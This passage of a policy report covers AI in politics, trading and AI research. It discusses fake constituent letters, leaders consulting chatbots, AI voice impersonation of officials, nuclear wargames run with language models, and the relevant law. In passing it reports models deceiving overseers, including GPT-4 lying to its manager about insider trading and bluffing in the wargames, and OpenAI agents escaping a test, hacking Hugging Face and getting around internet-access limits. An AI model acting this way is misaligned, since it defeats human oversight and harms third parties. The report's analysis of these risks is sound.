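A reply also doesn't show that a letter influenced the legislator. An assistant may have sent a standard answer, and a legislator who wrote back personally may still have voted as planned. The experiment shows that machine-written letters can pass as real ones. This matters mainly because politicians count letters as well as read them, so the sender doesn't have to argue better than a human lobbyist. Suppose a legislator gets 40 real letters about a bill, 10 in favour and 30 against. If somebody adds 60 machine-written letters in favour, the share in favour rises from 25% to 70%, although no voter has changed their mind.

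People were sending regulators fake public comments before language models could write well. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality (the equal treatment of internet traffic). An organized campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million of them, and a student on the other side used a script to send 7 million. The fakes were easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total, but a language model can word every comment differently.

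Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. A poll is harder to flood with fakes, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. They also expect officials to become more sceptical of letters in general, which would hurt the real voters who write them.

### Leaders who ask a chatbot

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools for a "second opinion". *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He named ChatGPT and LeChat, a French chatbot. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that, after critics objected, his spokesperson said he did not use sensitive information.

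His remarks are evidence that a head of government consulted chatbots, but not that they changed any of his decisions. To find out whether they did, somebody would need to know what he thought before and after each conversation. His first question is a request for facts, but a chatbot can also influence him through its choice of facts. Suppose ten countries have tried a policy and it worked in five. An answer that describes three of the successes and none of the failures would mislead him even if every statement in it were true.

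Even a small bias in a chatbot's answers could change close decisions. Suppose a leader approves every proposal she rates above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a slanted answer raises each rating by 2 points. If her ratings are spread evenly over the scale, this changes about two decisions in a hundred, and she would have no reason to notice. A company or government that could add such a slant to a popular chatbot might influence many leaders at once.

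Kristersson's second question is a sensible precaution against flattery. Chatbots can be too agreeable, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users. A leader who asks only why her plan is good will probably get a list of reasons, whatever the plan. Powerful people have always had this problem with their staff, and an assistant that flatters might make it worse because it is available at any hour and, unlike staff, faces no professional consequences for agreeing with a bad idea.

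A model can also influence a leader who never opens a chatbot. If an official uses a model to shorten a 40-page report to one page, the model's output determines what is left out, and the minister who reads that page may not know that a model was involved. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that leaders could come to rely on AI advice so much that they carry it out with minimal deliberation, in effect leaving the decisions to the model. They mention that the US Department of Defense was already testing five language models for military planning in July 2023. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models were already advising human strategists and shaping their discussions, although nobody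 was giving a chatbot control of missile silos.

### Impostors

In mid-June 2025, an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under a name that looked like the official email address of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable obtained by CBS News (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*). At least two of them received voicemails. The State Department sent the cable to all US embassies and consulates as a warning, but it did not name the people contacted (Fortune, 2025).

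This was one of many such attempts. The FBI had warned in May 2025 that people were impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, and that many of the targets were current or former senior officials. That December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced the activity to 2023 and added White House staff, cabinet-level officials and members of Congress to the list of those impersonated.

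The December warning describes a fairly standard method:

1. The impostor sends a text message on a subject the target knows well.
2. Almost immediately, the impostor asks to move to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp.
3. The conversation continues with questions about trade or security policy, an offer to arrange a meeting with the president, or talk of a seat on a company's board.
4. The impostor asks for something, such as money, a copy of a passport, an introduction to somebody else, or a code that gives access to the target's contacts.

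An impostor who obtains an introduction or a contact list can use it to approach new people. The FBI doesn't report how many targets complied, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its warnings. But an impostor can fail often and still fool someone. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts on different officials would have about an 87% chance of fooling at least one.

Impersonation has worked on people outside politics. According to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do*, the Italian bank Fideuram reportedly lost $108m in 2026 after a fake message from its group's chief executive and a call in which AI imitated a lawyer's voice. Earlier, an employee of the engineering firm Arup made 15 transfers worth £20m after a video call with fake colleagues. Criminals also impersonate political leaders to steal from other people. *Southeast Asia's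 scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that a fake prime minister of Singapore appeared on a Zoom call that helped scammers take US$3.8m from one victim. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes an FBI warning about similar frauds before the US midterms.

The AI in these cases copied a voice or a face, and it did not need to argue well because the victims trusted the person they thought they were dealing with. This is closer to forgery than to the persuasion that the trials measured. A simple remedy is to look up the person's number independently and call back. That works however good the copy is, provided that officials do it even when a message from their boss sounds urgent.

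### Models in the role of national leaders

Researchers have also put models in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which eight copies of a model each governed a country for 14 days. Every day the copies exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tried five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each, and gave every action a score:

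score = 2^x − 4

Here x goes from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike. A nuclear strike therefore scores 60, as much as 15 acts of posturing, while de-escalation scores −2.

No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, even in simulations that began without a conflict. In those simulations, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear, compared with about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4-Base once justified a strike by saying, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 used no nuclear weapons. These models date from 2023, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

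Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and let them bluff. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

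| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Signals that matched actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72–75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 72–75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

The win figures exclude three games in which a model played against a copy of itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of all games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* mentions only threats of nuclear strikes in 95% of games, which understates the result. In about 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

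When little was at stake, Claude usually did what it had announced, which made it look reliable. At higher levels of conflict, it went further than it had announced in most cases. In one game it announced nuclear posturing but chose a strategic nuclear threat, explaining privately that its military position was catastrophic. Its opponents could see its past behaviour but failed to adapt to this pattern.

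*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that once a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game's software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one, but never replaced it with a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Gemini deliberately chose the third. The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions, which gives a calmer impression than the 95% figure for games.

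The accident rule may also make the models look more deceptive. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a level of 725 and chose to act at 725, but the software raised its action to 1,000. Payne writes that it signalled 725 and acted at 1,000. If he counted other accidents in the same way, some of the mismatches between signal and action were not lies. Accidents can't explain all of them, since Claude's strategic threat was deliberate.

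The lack of concessions may also reflect the game more than the models, since conceding may have been a bad move. A player won by gaining territory and forcing the other side to back down, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when it held back. The rules also allowed bluffing, so bluffing in the game is weaker evidence of dishonesty than GPT-4's lies to its manager about insider trading.

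Playing a leader is a different task from manipulating one. The models in these games already had the power to act and did not have to win over a cabinet or a parliament. The players they deceived were other models, which may be easier or harder to fool than a president. The games are more relevant to advice, because a model that favours escalation could push a leader it advises towards conflict without any intention to manipulate her. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

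Meta's program Cicero came closer to testing manipulation because it negotiated with people. In 2022 it played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private messages. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But as Rivera and colleagues point out, its planning came mainly from a separate algorithm rather than its language model. Payne notes that earlier programs had reached superhuman levels in versions of the game without messages. Cicero may therefore have won mostly by choosing better moves, so its rank doesn't show how well it persuaded people, and those people were risking only the loss of a game.

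A better experiment would put people with government experience in charge of one side in a crisis game and randomly assign them an adviser. Some would get a neutral model, and others a model with secret instructions to steer them towards a particular decision. A third group could have a human adviser with the same secret instructions. Comparing how often the three groups chose that decision would show how far each kind of adviser can manipulate experienced decision-makers. Giving some participants a staff would show how much a staff protects them from manipulation.

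### What protects leaders and what exposes them

Leaders usually make important decisions inside institutions that give other people a chance to object. A finance ministry may oppose a plan that the defence ministry likes, lawyers check whether it is legal, and a parliament may have to vote on it. Intelligence services can check a surprising claim against other sources. Even if a model completely convinced a prime minister, the policy might not change, whereas someone persuaded to give to charity in a trial needs nobody's approval.

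These defences work only on influence that passes through them. The fake Rubio contacted people directly on a messaging app, and Kristersson said he used chatbots himself. If a leader forms an opinion in a private chat with a chatbot and presents it to the cabinet as her own, her colleagues can challenge the argument but may not think to ask where it came from.

A campaign has to persuade thousands of voters to change the result of a close election, but a single minister may be able to approve a contract or block a merger. Somebody who wants that decision can spend months studying her speeches, friends and worries. Personal targeting added little in the persuasion trials, but none tested an effort on this scale. High stakes give attackers a reason to make that effort and the minister's staff a reason to be careful, so it isn't obvious which side benefits more.

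Procedures take time that a crisis may not allow. If a president has ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack, few people can check the advice she gets. The advice itself might also be different in a crisis. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no deadline but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline and was about to lose. Officials who had learned to trust a model's caution in ordinary work might get very different advice in an emergency, when they would have the least time to question it.

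Rival advisers protect a leader only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of fooling each of five advisers, and the leader follows the majority. If the advisers judge independently, the majority is fooled about 6% of the time. If all five ask the same model and believe its answer, they are right or wrong together, and the figure rises to 20%. Because only a few companies supply the best models, this could happen in a cabinet whose members think they are judging independently, or in several allied governments at once.

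Rival governments might use the same model too. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached a decisive result in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could be due to chance or the scenario. A government could reduce its dependence on one model by having some advisers work without AI or with another company's model. A second model helps less if both were trained on much of the same text and make similar mistakes.

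## Rules for trading, persuasion and automated research

Governments have to decide what traders, campaigns and AI companies may do with AI models. The rules for trading are the most detailed because exchanges have dealt with faulty programs for decades. The rules on persuasion are newer and have many exceptions. AI companies have mostly set their own limits on automated research.

### Limits and switches in trading

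Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines any part of an order, such as its price or size, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Software that only passes orders to an exchange doesn't count. In a February briefing that also touches on AI, the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026), considers trading algorithmic even when people intervene in the process, as JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains. The definition therefore probably includes a language model that chooses the size of an order for a trader to approve. Although the rules are binding, ESMA's briefing on them is not, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

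The main duties are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. A firm that trades by algorithm must:

- test the program away from the live market, and make sure that it does not behave in unintended ways or add to disorder
- have a person chosen by senior management authorize it
- set limits in advance on the number of investments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it holds
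- test once a year that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months
- know which program, trader or client is responsible for every order
- be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality"

A firm that buys its software from somebody else remains fully responsible for meeting these duties.

The closest American equivalent is the market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. According to SEC staff, the broker must also check each order separately and reject any with an unreasonable price or size. When the SEC adopted the rule, it required brokers to have direct and exclusive control over these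 limits and checks, so a customer's AI agent should not be able to raise its own limit.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's program ran out of control in 2012, and Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under it. Most of the program's orders were too small for a check on single orders to stop. According to the SEC, Knight had set a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Such mistakes are still common enough that FINRA, which regulates American brokers, warns about them. Its *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable limits and firms that exempt some types of order from their price checks.

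Exchanges also use *circuit breakers*, which pause trading after a large price move. In the United States, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends the day's trading. In Europe, each exchange sets its own circuit breakers. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the British copy of the EU rules for exchanges, also requires exchanges to set policies on members' kill switches and on suspending a member's access.

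These controls work better against one faulty program than against many small ones that do the same thing.

| Control | One program sends orders by mistake | Thousands of small agents sell together |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order | Stops only very large or badly priced orders | Lets them through |
| Limit on a customer's total | Stops it, if the limit is low enough | Lets them through |
| Kill switch | Stops it once somebody notices | Needs many brokers to act at once |
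| Pause in one share | Gives staff five minutes to find the fault | Gives other buyers five minutes to arrive |
| Market-wide halt | Does nothing unless the whole market falls | Stops them after a fall of 7% |

A kill switch also has to be used quickly. Knight lost about $10m a minute on average, so if staff had taken five minutes to decide, the delay would have cost it about $50m. The switch only cancels orders that have not yet gone through, so the firm still owns whatever the program has bought.

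A firm must repeat its tests and get fresh approval after a substantial update, but it is unclear what counts as one for an AI agent. Such an update is easy to recognize when a programmer has rewritten the code. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a regulators' report warning that an agent's abilities can also change when it gets a new tool or prompt. The company that supplies the model may also replace it without telling the firm. Fully testing every new prompt would make agents slow and expensive to use, but without any retesting the firm could end up running an agent very different from the one it tested.

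### When nobody intended or agreed anything

Regulators can punish a firm for skipping these tests without proving what anyone was thinking, but it is harder to punish a firm for something that a properly tested program learned by itself.

Cartel law requires some kind of contact between rivals. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", and Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Courts have long allowed companies to watch each other's prices and react, because otherwise a petrol station could break the law by matching the one across the road. The simulated traders that learned to keep their orders small only watched and reacted too, so if two real funds had trained them separately, a prosecutor would find no agreement. The case would be different if both funds had bought a program knowing that it would coordinate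 their trades.

Market-abuse law also depends on intent, which is hard to prove when a program does the trading. Navinder Sarao's large fake orders in 2010 were spoofing, which American law defines as placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The general American rule against securities fraud requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, at least recklessness. If a program learns by trial and error that cancelling orders is profitable, there are no emails to show intent, and its owner may not know what it is doing.

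The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is better suited to this problem. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about a price, and a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. But the regulation does little about collusion, because a program that trades less than it could sends no obviously false signal.

A law could instead ban profits above the competitive level, however they came about, but regulators would have to know that level. Dou and colleagues could calculate it only because they had designed the market. Hiding past prices stopped the collusion in their simulation, but in a real market it would be a poor way to protect investors.

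Testing firms' trading programs together seems more promising. The EU rules let a firm test its program in its own environment, where the rivals are usually imitations, but collusion may appear only when the real programs trade with each other. A regulator could run several firms' programs in one simulated market. However, the firms would have to hand over some of their most valuable secrets, and the result would become less reliable each time a firm updated its program.

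### Human approval and market-wide stops

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. Its recommendations are not binding, but national regulators often build on them. In June 2026 it published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarizes them.

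The FSB found little evidence of fully autonomous trading with generative AI, so its advice on agents is mostly about preparing for future use. It suggested that firms list the actions an agent may never take and those that need a person's approval, and record the agent's main steps. It also suggested requiring human approval, or two authorizations, for transactions above a certain value, and looking for "rubber-stamping", where staff approve everything the agent recommends.

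The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that this version calls for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that they "do not reason like humans". That seems wise, since much of what keeps employees honest, such as fear of losing a job or going to prison, may not work on a program.

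A limit on the value of each transaction is easy to get around, even by accident. If purchases above $1m need approval, an agent can split a $10m purchase into 20 orders of $500,000 and need no approval at all. Good trading programs split large orders anyway to reduce their effect on the price. To work, the limit would have to apply to the total the agent buys over a day or a week.

Having a person approve every order is hardly practical either. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) calls relying on a person for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". Suppose an agent places 2,000 orders a day and one of them is harmful. At a minute per order, checking them takes about 33 hours of work. If the reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the good orders, they will stop about 40 of them a day to catch one bad one. Most firms would soon tell the reviewers to be less strict.

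Breeden also worries about a danger that no single firm can control. Even if every firm supervises its agents well, the agents might all sell in response to the same news. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of herding, which could help answer it.

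Existing trading halts stop all traders, including AI agents, once prices fall far enough. A halt aimed only at AI could come earlier, but an exchange would have to know which orders came from AI. Such a halt might also remove dealers from the market, and the Flash Crash got worse when dealers withdrew.

Experience with market-wide stops is mixed. In 2010 a five-second pause was enough for futures prices to start recovering. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that ended the day's trading after a 7% fall. It halted trading twice in its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. A common explanation is that people rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. AI agents that knew the threshold could do the same much faster, so the simulations should probably test how agents behave just before a stop as well as after it.

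### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that manipulate people. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35m or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four conditions narrow the main ban:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
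3. As a result, somebody makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or difficult social or economic situation in a harmful way.

The ban doesn't require proof that the company intended harm, so it avoids the main difficulty of American market-abuse law. But the models that out-persuaded champion debaters would probably not violate it. They gave reasons, many of them accurate, and on average they cost people in the charity trial only pennies. A model that lied to get a minister to block a merger would fit the four conditions much better.

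Elections are a difficult case for the ban. The European Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and it is unclear which of these someone suffers by voting for a different party. If a slanted chatbot moved millions of people by half a point each, perhaps no individual would suffer significant harm, but the election result might change.

The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence votes as "high-risk", and their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, The National Law Review reported. The duties will not apply to an ordinary chatbot with a political slant, because influencing votes is not its intended purpose.

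A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Advertisements must carry a label and name who paid for them, and advertisers need explicit consent to target people online using their personal data. A text agent paid for by a campaign would probably have to comply, but ChatGPT's answer to a voter's question about a candidate is not an advertisement. The consent rule protects privacy but may do little to limit persuasion, because personal targeting added so little in the trials. Google and Meta stopped running political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

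### American law on political persuasion

The United States has no comparable ban, and one would be hard to write because the Constitution protects political speech and even many lies. Federal agencies have mostly applied older laws. After the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need consent. The ruling does not affect AI agents that communicate by typing. The commission also fined the consultant behind the call $6m.

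The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules for AI. It said the existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for a candidate applies regardless of the technology. The ban would cover a fake statement attributed to a rival's campaign, but not a chatbot that generates long, honest arguments for the campaign using it.

More than half of US states have laws on political deepfakes, which mostly require a label or ban deceptive fakes close to an election. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two such laws in California, one because it conflicted with the federal law that protects online platforms and the other because it violated free speech rights.

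Another California law, from 2018, is more relevant to the persuasion trials. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. The law applies only to websites and apps with at least 10 million American visitors a month, and operators can comply by clearly stating that the account is a bot. In 2025, Illinois went further in one narrow field by prohibiting companies from offering therapy by AI, where a chatbot could gain an unusual amount of trust.

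Neither the EU nor the American rules define when a large amount of one-sided information becomes manipulation. A ban on lies would probably leave most of AI's persuasive effect intact, because the effect did not seem to depend on false claims in the trials.

### Persuasion in the companies' own rules

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023), its internal rules for dangerous abilities, included persuasion. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at a similar task. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in the April 2025 edition. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

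That September, Google DeepMind did the opposite by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model reaches the threshold if somebody could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind has to look for this ability before it releases a model, while OpenAI relies more on catching customers who misuse a model after release.

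The difference matters most for conversations that the company can't easily recognize as political campaigning. Neither framework defines how large a shift on an opinion scale would be too large, and neither restricts openly available models, which other people can train to be more persuasive.

Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks they must assess. The code's description of this risk mentions attempts to influence powerful decision-makers as well as large populations. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce major risks. OpenAI therefore still has to examine persuasion under EU law, although its own 2025 framework no longer tracks it. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had announced it would rewrite its safety rules.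 The company was responding to a hacking incident, so the rewrite would not necessarily bring persuasion back.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

The main companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Makes a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or works as a superhuman research scientist |
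| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |
| Anthropic | Doubles the pace of progress |

OpenAI promises strong security at "High". At "Critical" it promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

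It is hard to tell when a company has crossed one of these lines. For example, the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic includes 2, so the company could sincerely place itself on either side of its threshold. The result also depends on the comparison period. If research had already sped up by a third before the period METR used, 1.9 times that pace would be about 2.5 times the earlier one.

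OpenAI's lower threshold is even vaguer, because reasonable people could disagree about whether its "automated research intern" is equivalent to a mid-career engineer. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and judging strictly costs it money.

### State laws, a voluntary accord and the pauses

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The last requirement is the most relevant to automated research, because a developer can use an AI to help build its successor before releasing either one.

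Under the law, a single incident counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1bn of damage to property. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, so a stock market crash caused by an AI would not meet the definition through investors' losses alone, however large. The law doesn't require outside permission to automate research, and its highest penalty is $1m per violation.

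New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026, according to WXXI News. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3m for repeated violations. Neither state limits how fast a company's research may go. President Trump opposes such state laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

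The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

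The companies have shown they can stop when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA lists the incident among the reasons for regulators' concern. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would stop other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

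All of these pauses followed failures of control that outsiders could understand, rather than a threshold for research speed. A benchmark index that grows 1.9 times as fast is much easier to explain away than a hacked company, and a company that stops risks falling behind its rivals. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead, according to Semafor. This is similar to the position of the ten traders, who would all earn more if they held back, although each does even better by cheating.

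Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development. An open agreement between rivals to slow down might break cartel laws, which do little about programs that collude without communicating. A government could solve this by exempting safety agreements from cartel law or by ordering the slowdown.

### Remedies set against the evidence

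Disclosure is the most common remedy and probably the weakest against persuasion. Labels made no significant difference in the trial by Gallegos and colleagues, and most of the AI-made advertisements found during the 2026 midterm campaign had no label. Warning people beforehand has worked better, but no labeling law requires it. Disclosure to regulators is more useful, since an incident report can reveal a danger the public cannot see.

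The same evidence suggests limiting political chatbots, or perhaps only those a campaign pays for, to short replies, which none of these laws does. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over coached debaters. Such a limit would also make the chatbots less informative, and in the United States it would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge.

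Human approval depends on what the reviewer sees. In the insider-trading simulation, a manager who relied on GPT-4's explanation would have approved the trade. Approval works better when reviewers have a separate record of what the agent read and did. They also need to be able to refuse without hurting their careers.

Limits on access work well when someone can enforce them. A broker can block an agent's orders, and the FSB recommends giving agents only the permissions they need. The Hugging Face attack is a warning that a capable agent may get around such limits. Access limits do little to curb persuasion, because anyone can download a persuasive model. For automated research, they could increase the danger of a coup that Davidson and his co-authors described, by giving only a few people access to the strongest models.

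Audits would help most with automated research, where outsiders can see little. METR's visit to Anthropic produced a much better estimate than the company's public statements did, but METR could not publish most of its best evidence. An auditor would be more useful if it could show a regulator the evidence it is not allowed to publish, but the White House accord does not create an auditor with legal powers. In trading, EU firms carry out a yearly validation, which is mainly a self-assessment.

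How well liability deters harm depends on the size of the penalty. Knight paid the SEC $12m, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it, so the fine gave it little extra reason to be careful. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65bn a year. A company of that size earns California's maximum penalty in about eight minutes, while an EU fine of 7% of revenue would come to more than $4bn. But no fine can deter tacit collusion if such collusion is legal. Victims also have trouble suing. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to software sold from December 2026, covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a bad investment or a changed vote.

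### Is existing law enough?

The financial industry thinks regulators already have most of what they need. GFMA (2026), a global association of financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" and not to let its examples become detailed requirements. The Bank of England took a similar view in April. In her letter to Parliament, Breeden said that many firms consulted in 2022 saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, and that the Bank's 2023 principles for checking models already apply to AI.

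There is a good case for rules that apply to all trading programs, whether or not they use AI. Knight's program and the one that started the Flash Crash had little or no intelligence, so a rule for AI would not have covered either. A limit on total orders works whether the cause is a language model's mistake or a forgotten line of code, and regulators don't have to argue about which programs count as AI. Rules written for a particular technology also go out of date. A law on AI trading from 2020 would probably have covered price-predicting software but not agents that rewrite their own plans.

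In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The committee asked for stress tests designed around AI, and wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct supervision by the end of 2026. Breeden rejected the accusation and described the Bank's work on scenarios and simulations, but confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any providers.

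By June, Breeden sounded closer to the committee. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones might be necessary. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that her speech followed years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient.

A law can be neutral about technology and still assume that a person makes the decisions. American fraud and cartel laws do, because they depend on whether somebody intended to deceive or agreed to collude. Rules on order sizes and testing don't depend on intent or agreement, so they should work about as well for agents as for older programs. One fix would be to hold a firm responsible for its agent's trades as if an employee who knew everything the agent knew had made them. Under that rule, the firm in the GPT-4 simulation would have committed insider trading, even though it had told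 the model not to. The rule would not help against tacit collusion, which is also legal when people do it.
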